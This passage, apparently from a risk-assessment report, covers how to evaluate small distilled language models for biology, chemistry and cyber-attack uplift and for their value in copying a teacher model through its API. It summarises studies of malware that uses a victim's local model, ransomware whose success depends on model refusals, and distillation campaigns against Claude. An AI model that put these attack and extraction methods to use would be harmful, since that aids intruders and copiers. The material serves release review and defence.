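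Under this scoring, a model that judges nine statements correctly and one incorrectly scores zero, though its advice might still help someone in a laboratory. A score near zero could therefore hide a good deal of partial help. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues also counted how many statements they would have to add or remove to correct each answer. A reviewer of a small model should do the same.

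The pre-release GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the full VCT, higher than any other model SecureBio had tested and every human expert who took the test. Meta used only the 101 questions that don't need images, so its scores are not directly comparable. The table shows them beside scores on WMDP and BioLP-Bench, an open-ended test in which the model has to find the mistake that would make a laboratory procedure fail. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

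| Model | WMDP biology | VCT, text only | BioLP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code World Model | 78.1 ± 2.3 | 23.8 ± 6.2 | 17.7 ± 2.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 ± 2.0 | 25.7 ± 8.0 | 12.5 ± 2.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 ± 1.8 | 27.3 ± 7.4 | 15.9 ± 2.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 ± 1.9 | 40.7 ± 8.3 | 25.0 ± 3.1 |

Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b score about the same on WMDP, which tests factual knowledge, but gpt-oss-120b scores much higher on both troubleshooting tests. So a good WMDP score doesn't show that a model can troubleshoot, and two models with the same score may pose quite different risks.

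### Does troubleshooting shrink more than facts?

If troubleshooting ability disappears faster than factual knowledge as models get smaller, a phone-sized model could do well on WMDP and still be little practical use to an attacker. Meta's results provide some support for this. The Code World Model's score above chance on WMDP biology is 87% of gpt-oss-120b's, but its raw scores on the VCT and BioLP-Bench, where guessing contributes little, are only 58% and 71% of gpt-oss-120b's. The Gemma 4 results suggest the same about planning, since E2B keeps a much smaller share of the 31B model's score on long tasks than on exam questions.

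Yet size explains the pattern poorly. Qwen3-Coder has fifteen times as many parameters as the Code World Model and scores 5 points higher on facts, but the two do not clearly differ on the VCT, and the smaller model does better on BioLP-Bench. Reasoning may partly explain why gpt-oss-120b stands out, since Meta ran it at its highest reasoning setting. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* likewise found that models that reason before answering generally do better on hazardous-knowledge tests. Neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning. But developers now train phone-sized models to reason too, which could make them better at troubleshooting than their size suggests.

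Meta's smallest model is still four times the size of an 8-billion-parameter model, and SecureBio's comparison concentrates on leading models, so neither shows how a phone-sized model performs on the VCT. Current evidence makes it reasonable to expect such a model to score below the experts, but a reviewer should still test it before shipping it. The test takes far less effort than the training did and could produce a result within days.

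### What happens when novices use the models

Benchmarks measure the model alone. But two studies from February 2026 measured what people with little biology experience could do with a model's help, and their results were very different.

Zhang and colleagues gave novices difficult computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices had only the internet, and others could also use several language models. On the VCT, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for those without models and 22.2% for experts. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate across all the tasks. This figure appears to be an odds ratio, because accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to three and a half times.

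The participants could use some of the strongest models available in mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Research, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. The study had no condition with only a small model. It also had few participants. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds did the multiple-choice and written tasks, including the VCT. Some participants had experience testing language models, which an ordinary novice would lack.

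On many tests, the models alone did better than novices using them. On a test of molecular biology methods, for instance, models alone averaged 49% and novices using them scored 25%. A benchmark score can therefore overestimate what an inexperienced user could do with a model. This applies at least as much to small models, since they make more mistakes and their users may be unable to spot them.

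Only one task showed no advantage from using models, and in that task Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper. Participants without models scored 58% and those with models scored 53%. In the other tasks, the models may have mostly helped people find the right information, in which case a small model with a good document collection might provide much of the same benefit. But this evidence is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some of the models refused to help.

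In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that model the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce.

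These participants could also use frontier models from OpenAI (o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 or a GPT-4 model), Google (the Gemini 2.5 models) and Anthropic (Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4). GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available during the trial. The models' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, were switched off, so blocked answers probably don't explain the result.

The models may still have helped. People who had them reached more of the intermediate steps, and 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the models multiplied the success rate by about 1.4 on average, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had expected, so the trial had little power to detect even a doubling of the completion rate. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about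 four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, a common procedure, but often made mistakes in the cloning task, which required them to analyse DNA sequences and recommend particular materials. A phone-sized model is more likely to retain the common procedure than the specialist skill. But common procedures are the easiest to find elsewhere, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

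Together, the two studies suggest that language models greatly improve a novice's answers but, so far, only modestly improve what the novice can do in the laboratory. A phone-sized model should help less than a frontier model, so the laboratory result is probably an upper limit for novices using today's small models. Gemma 4 E2B, for example, still scores lower on graduate science than DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student from January 2025. But the laboratory trial can't rule out a sizeable benefit even from the frontier models, and it didn't include people with laboratory training, who may be better at using a model's advice and catching its errors. The trial's result also applies only to models from 2025, and small models will keep improving.

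A developer can't run a trial with hundreds of people before each release, but it could run a smaller version of Zhang and colleagues' study. One group would use the student model, another would use a public model of the same size, and a third would use only the internet. This would directly measure how much a phone-sized model helps, at least with work on a computer.

### Results that should stop a release

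The release should stop if the student outscores the best public model of similar size on hazardous biology or chemistry by more than the reviewer's preset limit, but has no such lead in ordinary science. This result is especially serious if the lead remains both on the robust questions and when the answer options are hidden, because exam technique is then unlikely to explain it.

If the same fine-tuning raises the student's score much more than the public model's, the student probably already had related knowledge that the earlier tests missed. The reviewer should also stop the release if the student repeatedly solves troubleshooting problems that are too hard for the strongest public model an attacker could run at home.

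A student that matches the experts on the VCT needs attention even if public models match them too. Meta released the Code World Model, which scored about as well as the experts, because other open-weight models scored at least as high. Those scores show that the release added little to what attackers already had, but a developer using a frozen baseline should still remove the student's ability and retest it before shipping.

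### Results that leave doubt

A WMDP biology score between 60% and 80% is not enough to decide whether to ship a model, because public models of the same size score similarly and the test measures little about troubleshooting. A score near 25% is more reassuring, provided the model tried to answer and its score stayed near 25% after fine-tuning. If the model then does well with a document search tool, the reviewer knows only that the facts are missing from the weights, and should check whether a public model does equally well with the same documents.

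Similar scores on a short test also leave uncertainty about which model is more capable. The Code World Model scored 1.9 points below Qwen3-Coder on the text-only VCT, but the test has only 101 questions, so the margin of error on that difference is about 10 points either way. Its true score could be as much as 8 points higher than Qwen3-Coder's.

The largest gap in these tests is chemical weapons. Apart from WMDP's 408 chemistry questions, Meta's tests concentrate on biology, and the VCT covers only virology. A student model could pass all of them without anyone checking whether it can solve practical chemistry problems. The developer should record that risk as unmeasured in its release decision until it has had chemists write and grade a private test of this ability.

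## Testing a small model for cyber-attack skill

A computer can check most results of a cyber-attack test. The tester doesn't need a panel of experts or an eight-week laboratory trial to see whether a model broke into a test machine. But because a small model can be good at one skill and very poor at another, a reviewer has to test three abilities separately: recalling security facts, finding a flaw in supplied code, and carrying out a long attack with software tools.

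Question sets, such as the cybersecurity part of WMDP, test recall, and the reviewer should allow for guessing when interpreting the scores, as with biology. To test whether a model can find flaws, the reviewer gives it code and asks whether the code is vulnerable and why. Tests of long attacks include capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a deliberately weak system and retrieve hidden text, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many computers.

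Averaging these abilities hides the differences between them. *DefenderBench* (2025) combines eight scores from various security tasks. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 55%, but its individual scores ranged from 17% to 88%. One task was to take over a simulated network of 12 computers. Two models small enough for a phone, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini, each scored 8.33%, which is one computer in twelve. That computer was apparently the one where the attack begins, since these models generally failed to take over any others. Llama 3.3 70B took over all 12 in all five runs.

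Both small models date from 2024. Small models have since become much better at using tools, but they are still weak at it, as Gemma 4's scores showed.

### Why long attacks are hard for small models

Errors accumulate over a long task. If an attack has 32 steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds only $0.9^{32}$, or about 3%, of the time. If the model detects each failure and can retry that step once with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole attack 72%. Recovering from errors can therefore matter more than avoiding them, but to recover, the model has to detect that something went wrong and keep track of what it has already tried.

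Memory is a particular problem on small devices. In *Living off the Local Model*, Fleshman and Lucas (2026) tested a version of Gemini Nano in Chrome that can hold 9,216 tokens at a time. If each step of an attack added 500 tokens of instructions and results, the model would run out of room after 18 steps. Fleshman and Lucas worked around this limit by saving intermediate results outside the conversation.

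In a simulated operation on a laptop, the model had to read a password from a photograph, use it to open an encrypted archive, work out which of five files contained a private key, and copy that file. With only a general goal, it succeeded in 60% of trials. It could carry out the individual steps but often didn't recognise when it had found what it needed, and wasted its limited actions. With a numbered plan and a checklist of finished steps, it succeeded in 82% of trials (41 of 50).

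In two of the nine failures, Gemini Nano copied the wrong file. In the other seven, it misread the password and corrected itself too late to finish. The test shows that a human can supply much of the planning a small model lacks, so a reviewer should test with and without a plan. It was a single short scenario with nobody defending the computer, so it doesn't show that Gemini Nano could attack a network.

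The surrounding software can also make up for a small model's weaknesses. *Shell or Nothing* (2025) tested TermiAgent, a program that manages memory and tools for a language model, five times on each of 230 test computers.

| Program | Model | Computers successfully attacked, of 230 |
|---|---|---|
| TermiAgent | Qwen3 4B | 137 |
| TermiAgent | Qwen3 1.7B | 67 |
| VulnBot, an earlier program | a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model | 5 |

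The smallest model in the table succeeded 13 times as often as one with about 18 times its parameters, because it had better software around it. A reviewer who used VulnBot would have concluded that even a 30-billion-parameter model was almost harmless. These attacks targeted single computers, though, and success on many of them doesn't imply that a 4-billion-parameter model could move through a company's network.

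### Small models and the flaws that Mythos found

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a large model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to it. Within days, Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could recognise some of the same flaws. If that meant small models could have found them unaided, there would be much more reason to worry about models on phones.

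But Fort had already done most of the search. Mythos had started with whole programs, while Fort took flaws that Anthropic had published and gave the models only the relevant code and some context. For a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, Fort told the models that a key value came from the network, where an attacker could control it. Some prompts also included hints about the kind of error to consider. The models had no tools and couldn't run anything.

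All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw. After publication, a reader pointed out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b also reported a flaw in the corrected version of the code. Fort then repeated the test several times on both versions. The table shows five of the models, with the letter grades Fort gave them on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system.

| Model | Parameters (active) | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Recognised the corrected code as safe | OpenBSD flaw |
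|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion (3.6 billion) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion (5.1 billion) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |

gpt-oss-20b labeled both the original and the corrected FreeBSD code vulnerable, so it did no better on them than a program that always answers "vulnerable". Its answers weren't simply guesses, because it explained the original flaw correctly and calculated how much space the code had left. But it gave a made-up reason why the corrected code was also unsafe. In a search through thousands of functions, a model that regularly did this would produce many false alarms, and someone would have to check them all to find the one real flaw.

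Fort concludes that the system around the model matters more than the model. He founded AISLE, a company that builds such systems, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but he published the transcripts and the unfavourable retest. He also acknowledges that giving the models isolated code and hints makes their results an upper limit on what they would achieve in an unaided search. The Decoder, a news site, reports that Vidoc Security also tried to reproduce Anthropic's results, but it used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so its attempt provides no evidence about small models.

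Using a flaw also takes much more than recognising it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos's ability to turn flaws into working components and combine those into complete attacks. Fort's models only discussed how an attack might work.

None of the five models would fit comfortably on a phone, but gpt-oss-20b is close to the larger of Apple's 2026 models in both total and active parameters, so it is a sensible public model to compare with it. When testing any student model, the reviewer should include corrected code among the test cases and record how much of the search someone did beforehand.

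### Why the 4-to-7-month lag doesn't describe phone models

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed similarly on cyber tasks to closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The estimate compares the strongest open models with the strongest closed ones. It doesn't measure how much skill remains when a developer makes a model small enough for a phone, so it doesn't imply that a phone model will be able to do today's frontier attacks by next spring.

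AISI used two kinds of test. The first had 70 narrow tasks, the easiest within a data analyst's ability and the hardest requiring over ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

The second was a set of cyber ranges, including a simulated corporate network with about 20 computers and a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours. On the ranges, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released almost seven months before it, while V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier when it came out. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that got stuck lacked the security skill for that step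 or had lost track of the wider plan.

A phone model could lag much further behind frontier models on long attacks. On *DefenderBench*'s simulated network, the two small models from 2024 did worse than GPT-3.5, from the family behind the original ChatGPT of 2022. To estimate a student's lag, a reviewer would have to run the student and a series of older frontier models on the same tasks and find which older model the student matches.

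Even among large open models, the lag varies with the task. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came too late for AISI's July estimate. The Decoder reports that AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later found K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading US models on offensive tasks. Its headline suggests that distillation may explain the gap. If so, students inherit less of their teachers' attack skill than of their general ability. But only a control could establish this, since a gap between two developers' models could have many other causes.

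AISI's estimate still matters for the marginal-gain test because public models are only months behind the frontier, so a stolen phone model would add little to most attacks. The exception is an attack that requires the model to run on the victim's own machine.

### Malicious software that uses the victim's own model

Malicious software that gets onto a computer with a language model may be able to misuse the model without copying its weights, by sending it requests as any other application would.

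The security company ESET (2025) announced the first known ransomware to use AI, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware locks or steals a victim's files and demands payment. PromptLock contained written instructions rather than finished attack code, and gpt-oss-20b turned them into new code each time PromptLock ran. ESET had found samples on a website where people upload suspicious files, but had not seen the ransomware used in an attack. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, PromptLock turned out two days later to be a university research prototype.

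In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) tested a ransomware prototype on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. They planted ten sensitive files among hundreds of ordinary ones and ran the attack ten times in each setting. The software identified 63% of the sensitive files on average with gpt-oss-20b and 69% with gpt-oss-120b, which is six times larger. The larger model often refused to extract the files' contents and succeeded at that stage in 10% to 40% of runs, while the smaller one succeeded in 90% to 100%. A smaller model can therefore be more useful to an attacker than a more capable one if it refuses less often.

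The prototype showed that an open model could direct each stage of an attack without a person involved, but not that an ordinary PC could run the model. Raz and colleagues ran the models on a separate server with 500 GB of memory and two large graphics processors. Their simulated PC had 8 GB of memory, and the file for gpt-oss-20b alone is about 14 GB. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock* points out that the attack would need a suitable model server running on the victim's system or reachable from it, which is unlikely in a typical network.

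An attacker could instead put a very small model inside the malware. In *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models with 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters on two narrow programming tasks that an intruder might need. The best result came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which produced at least one working program in five tries nearly 100% of the time when the researchers also described the method to follow. Hortea and colleagues still judge these models too demanding for widespread use in malware.

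An attacker doesn't have to bring a model if the computer already has one. When Fleshman and Lucas used Chrome's copy of Gemini Nano, no requests left the computer, so a provider had no account to close and a security team had no network traffic to notice. The attacker in their study had already gained access as an ordinary user and used the model to sort through what was on the computer, not to get in.

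The model was fairly good at finding files that contained passwords or other secrets. Given 500 files, half with real secrets and half with convincing decoys, it flagged 93% of the files with real secrets, and 65% of the files it flagged had one. When ordinary files replaced the decoys, that 65% rose to 90%. But Fleshman and Lucas didn't compare the model with existing secret-scanning programs, some of which also run offline. A reviewer assessing this risk should measure what the model adds to an ordinary script, because an intruder without the model would use a script.

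Desktop permissions offer little protection. On Windows, a program can usually read any file its user can read, and Chrome's security rules aren't designed to stop software that is already running as the user. Chrome requires a click before it first downloads the model, but this didn't stop Fleshman and Lucas's program. Google marked their report "Won't Fix".

Organisations can turn the model off with a Chrome policy that disables the built-in AI functions or one that deletes the model and blocks new downloads. Neither policy is on by default, and both also disable legitimate features. Fleshman and Lucas recommend that browser makers show users when a model is running, as they do for the camera and microphone, and let administrators see how often it is used.

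Phones are better protected because Android and iOS confine each app to its own files unless the user grants access to more, such as photos or contacts. A malicious app could give the phone's model only the data the app already had. These limits restrict what even a skilled model can access and do through the app, so a reviewer should test a model both on its own and in the app and operating system it will ship with.

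### Counting success over many attempts

Someone running a model locally pays only for electricity and time, so a low success rate per attempt can be misleading. Suppose a student succeeds at a task in 2% of attempts. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{100} = 1 - 0.133 \approx 87\%$$

This assumes that the attempts are independent, so each has a 2% chance of success whatever happened in the others. Often they aren't, because a model may fail for the same reason every time. The table shows three ways a model could average 2% success across a set of tasks, and the share of tasks it would complete at least once in each case.

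| Attempts per task | Every task has a 2% chance | Half have a 4% chance, half have none | 2% always succeed, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% | 2% |

The experiments above show both kinds of failure. In Fort's tests, gpt-oss-20b got the corrected FreeBSD code wrong three times out of three, and more attempts might not have helped. Gemini Nano misread the password in seven trials but eventually got it right in all of them. An average doesn't show which kind of failure a model has, so a reviewer should record the success rate for each task separately over many attempts.

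A short run of failures doesn't rule out cyber-attack skill. If a model fails a task 50 times in a row, its true success rate could still be almost 6%, using a 95% confidence limit. At that rate, it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts. To show with the same confidence that its chance of any success in 100 attempts is below 10%, a reviewer would need about 2,800 straight failures. On Fleshman and Lucas's laptop, Gemini Nano took about 1.4 seconds to process each request. At 20 requests per attempt, 2,800 attempts would take about 22 hours, which is practical for the few tasks that matter most.

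The reviewer should report results for both one attempt and 100 attempts, for the student and the public models. The 100-attempt result matters more when an attacker is searching downloaded code for a flaw, because they can keep trying without anyone noticing. The one-attempt result matters more when they are trying to break into a live system, where the first mistake may trigger an alarm. AISI's ranges don't yet include a penalty for triggering alarms.

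## Judging whether an extracted student helps to copy the teacher through its API

An attacker who wants more of the teacher's skill than a phone model contains can try distilling the teacher through its API. An extracted student might make this cheaper because it has already learned from the same teacher.

API distillation doesn't require an extracted student, and AI companies say that competitors already do it on a very large scale. The reviewer therefore has to estimate how much more a copier could do with the student than without it.

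### Distillation campaigns against Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports a combined total of over 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts targeted |
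|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Reasoning with tools, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

These are Anthropic's own claims. It says it identified the three companies from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from industry partners, but its announcement doesn't include the underlying records. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reports that none of the three had replied to requests for comment by publication. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Fox News that the companies' gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", though Anthropic couldn't measure them precisely. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg,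 2026) describes a public reaction that was sceptical partly because Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries.

OpenAI made a similar accusation on 12 February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. It told a US House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek was distilling US models and that Chinese companies were using third-party services to get around access restrictions. The broadest accusation comes from a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the original three companies, and lists Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT models and xAI's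 Grok among the targets.

Anthropic has since accused seven companies. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of another site's news report, reports 151 million exchanges for an Alibaba operation alone. That third-hand figure would be about nine times February's total. The US agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

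The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much skill a company obtained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude are less than a fifth of the 800,000 samples it used to train its own R1 students. But some of its prompts had Claude grade answers, and a developer can use grades to steer reinforcement learning, so the exchanges could matter more than one would expect from their number.

### Three ways a student could help

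Researchers who study model copying usually measure accuracy, the share of questions the copy gets right, and fidelity, the share on which the copy and the target give the same answer, right or wrong. A copy can be accurate without being faithful if it learned the subject from another source.

The most obvious possible advantage of an extracted student is that its behaviour has already moved towards the teacher's, so it might need fewer of the teacher's answers to get closer still. To measure this, a company that owns both models could fine-tune three models of the same size on the same teacher answers (the student, the control trained without the teacher, and the best public model) and record how many answers each needs to reach a given fidelity. Comparing the student with the control would show the effect of the earlier distillation, while comparing it with the public model would show how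 much an attacker gains from extraction. The company should also record whether the student and teacher started from the same initial weights, because traits may pass more easily between such models.

A second possible advantage is a shared tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. When student and teacher split text the same way, a copier can match their probabilities token by token. A shared tokenizer helps little if the service returns only text, because the copier can split that text again with any tokenizer. An experiment could train two small models from scratch that differ only in whether their tokenizer matches the teacher's, then distil the teacher into both, once from text and once from probabilities. If the matching tokenizer helps only with probabilities, it gives no advantage in copying a text-only service. Extracting the student also adds no tokenizer advantage if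 the developer has already published a model with the same tokenizer.

The student could also help the copier choose prompts. A copier can run a local model on many candidate prompts and pay for the teacher's answers only where the local model seems unsure. Any public model can be used this way, so the extracted student is more useful only if its uncertainty better predicts what the copy still has to learn from the teacher. The company could test this by training identical copies on equal numbers of the teacher's answers, with the prompts chosen at random, by a public model or by the student. This advantage could outlast the others because the copier can use the student only to select prompts and train a much larger model on the answers.

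### How the starting model affects copying

*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) measured how a copier's starting point changes the number of queries it needs. The target and the copiers were image classifiers that sort small photographs into ten categories. The copiers could see only the category the target chose, not its probabilities. One copier started from random weights, and another from weights already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The table shows each copier's fidelity to a target that had also started from ImageNet weights.

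| Queries | Copier starting from random weights | Copier starting from ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48.2% | 81.8% |
| 5,000 | 71.5% | 90.9% |
| 10,000 | 79.3% | 92.7% |
| 20,000 | 85.6% | 95.2% |
| 45,000 | 90.3% | 96.8% |

The pre-trained copier did slightly better with 5,000 queries than the copier that started from random weights did with 45,000. But the two also had different designs, and the pre-trained one had about four times as many parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the ninefold reduction in queries came from the starting weights. It also compares a pre-trained start with an untrained one, whereas anyone copying a language model can download a well-trained base for free. Judging whether an extracted student helps requires comparing a base related to the target with an equally good unrelated one.

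Another of their results comes closer to that comparison. A copier that started from ImageNet weights reproduced 51% of the mistakes of a target that had started the same way, but only 21% of the mistakes of a target with the same design that had started from random weights. Oliynyk and colleagues speculate that the matching starting points explain the difference. It could also arise because the first target made fewer than half as many mistakes (286 against 639 on 10,000 test images), and those may have been on images that most models get wrong.

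A strong starting model can make the copy more accurate than its target. The weakest target was 91.8% accurate, and a pre-trained model that learned from its answers reached 96.3%. The two models agreed on 92.0% of the images. Someone who mainly wants a capable model may therefore care more about the quality of the starting model than about its relationship to the target.

In an early result from 2020, Krishna and colleagues copied language services built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, using only the ability to send queries. Their copies performed competitively with the originals, according to *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025). Zhao and colleagues argue that copying gets easier as companies converge on similar designs, because the copier's model then has much in common with the target from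 the start.

The base model also mattered in Gudibande and colleagues' imitations of ChatGPT. More recently, in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models of similar size on answers from the same teacher, a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 43.6% to 73.4%, and DeepSeek-Math-7B from 23.7% to 73.2%. On the harder MATH set, DeepSeek-Math overtook Llama, rising from 6.2% to 32.7% while Llama rose from 13.5% to 28.2%.

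So a starting model's score before copying can be a bad guide to how well it will learn from the teacher. DeepSeek-Math's specialised training in mathematics probably gave it knowledge that the first test didn't reveal. An extracted student might also have knowledge that benchmarks miss, so the company has to run the copying experiment rather than rely on the student's scores. However, Diao and colleagues measured accuracy, and neither starting model was a student of that teacher.

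None of these experiments took a student from a shipped product and used it to copy that student's own teacher, so a reviewer should treat the size of the advantage as unknown. Older studies may not help much. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that they often didn't report whether the copier's model was pre-trained.

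### Why the advantage may be small

The companies that Anthropic accused all train their own large models. A company with a model like Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 has no reason to start over from a 3-billion-parameter model. Smaller copiers can download open-weight models far stronger than any phone model.

Starting from a 3-billion-parameter student also limits the result, because a model that small can store only so much and has trouble learning from a very strong teacher (the capacity gap). The copier could avoid these limits by training a larger model, but would then lose the head start from the student's weights.

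The student is also likely to be weakest at the skills copiers want most, such as long tasks with software tools, where Gemma 4 E2B fell far behind a larger Gemma 4 model. Copiers also want the newest teacher, but a student on a phone may come from one that its developer has already replaced. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

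Online services usually hide logits, which makes a shared tokenizer less useful and copying harder in general. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber report that copying worked better with probabilities than with labels alone in every study they reviewed that compared them. Many services also hide the model's full reasoning, but this protection is imperfect. Anthropic says that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

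However, hidden logits could make an extracted student more valuable. If the developer trained it on the teacher's full probabilities, it learned from information that the service never gives customers, and its own probabilities may be a rough substitute for the teacher's. This is the best reason to run the experiment even for a small student. The reviewer should find out whether the developer distilled from probabilities or only from text, because a student trained only on text had no more information per answer than a copier could buy.

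A copier has even less reason to extract a student when a related model is public. Google has published Gemma 4, the base of Gemini Nano 4, so extracting Nano 4 could help only through whatever Google changed afterward. A copier interested in Gemini could also use Gemma 4 instead of extracting one of Apple's models. Apple's students might still resemble Gemini more closely than Gemma 4 does in some subjects, but only a direct comparison would show whether they do.

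### Comparing query budgets

Someone copying the teacher through its API pays for each query and needs accounts, which the service may close. In their review, Oliynyk and colleagues point out that the number of queries is hard to relate to real attacks and that the price of those queries would be more informative.

In the example below, the copier wants a model that gives the same answer as the teacher on a chosen share of test questions. The numbers of exchanges are invented. The example assumes a price of 3 cents per exchange and about 690 exchanges per account, the average implied by Anthropic's figures.

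| Starting model | Exchanges for 60% fidelity | Exchanges for 70% | Exchanges for 80% | Cost of reaching 70% | Accounts for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted student, 3 billion parameters | 50,000 | 400,000 | cannot reach it | $12,000 | 580 |
| Control trained without the teacher | 100,000 | 800,000 | cannot reach it | $24,000 | 1,160 |
| Best public model of the same size | 90,000 | 700,000 | cannot reach it | $21,000 | 1,010 |
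| Public model, 30 billion parameters | 40,000 | 200,000 | 1,500,000 | $6,000 | 290 |

In this example the student really does benefit from its earlier distillation, because it needs half as many exchanges as the control. The saving that matters to an attacker is smaller. With $n$ for the number of exchanges needed, it is

$$Q = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{student}}}{n_{\text{public}}}$$

Against the public model of the same size, $Q$ is $1 - 400{,}000/700{,}000$, or 43%. Against the larger public model, it is −100%, because the student needs twice as many exchanges. A copier who can use the larger model therefore has no reason to use the student. One who wants a phone-sized copy would save 300,000 exchanges, $9,000 and roughly 430 accounts by using it.

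The money saved is unlikely to determine whether extracting the student is worthwhile, because the skilled work involved could easily cost more than $9,000. Even MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would cost only about $390,000 at the assumed price. Needing fewer accounts could matter more, since each account gives the service another chance to notice the campaign.

The student would have to cut the number of exchanges the public 3-billion-parameter model needs by a factor of 3.5 just to match the larger model at 70% fidelity. A ninefold saving, like the one in the image experiment, would be more than enough, but that experiment compared a trained starting model with an untrained one. A copier who trains the larger model could still benefit from using the student only to choose questions. If the student cut the 200,000 exchanges by 10% more than a public model could, the copier would save 20,000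 exchanges, or $600.

A reviewer can replace the invented numbers with measured ones by fine-tuning each starting model on different amounts of teacher answers. The test should include a narrow skill as well as general questions, because narrow skills can be much easier to imitate. If the student never needs fewer exchanges with the teacher than the best public model does, and is no better at choosing questions, the risk of API distillation is no reason to keep the student off devices.

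### Detecting copiers from their traffic

Even if the student helps, the teacher's owner can make copying through the API harder. Anthropic lists measures including systems that recognise distillation traffic, stricter account checks, and sharing technical indicators with other companies, but gives no costs for them. Researchers have measured three kinds of defence more closely.

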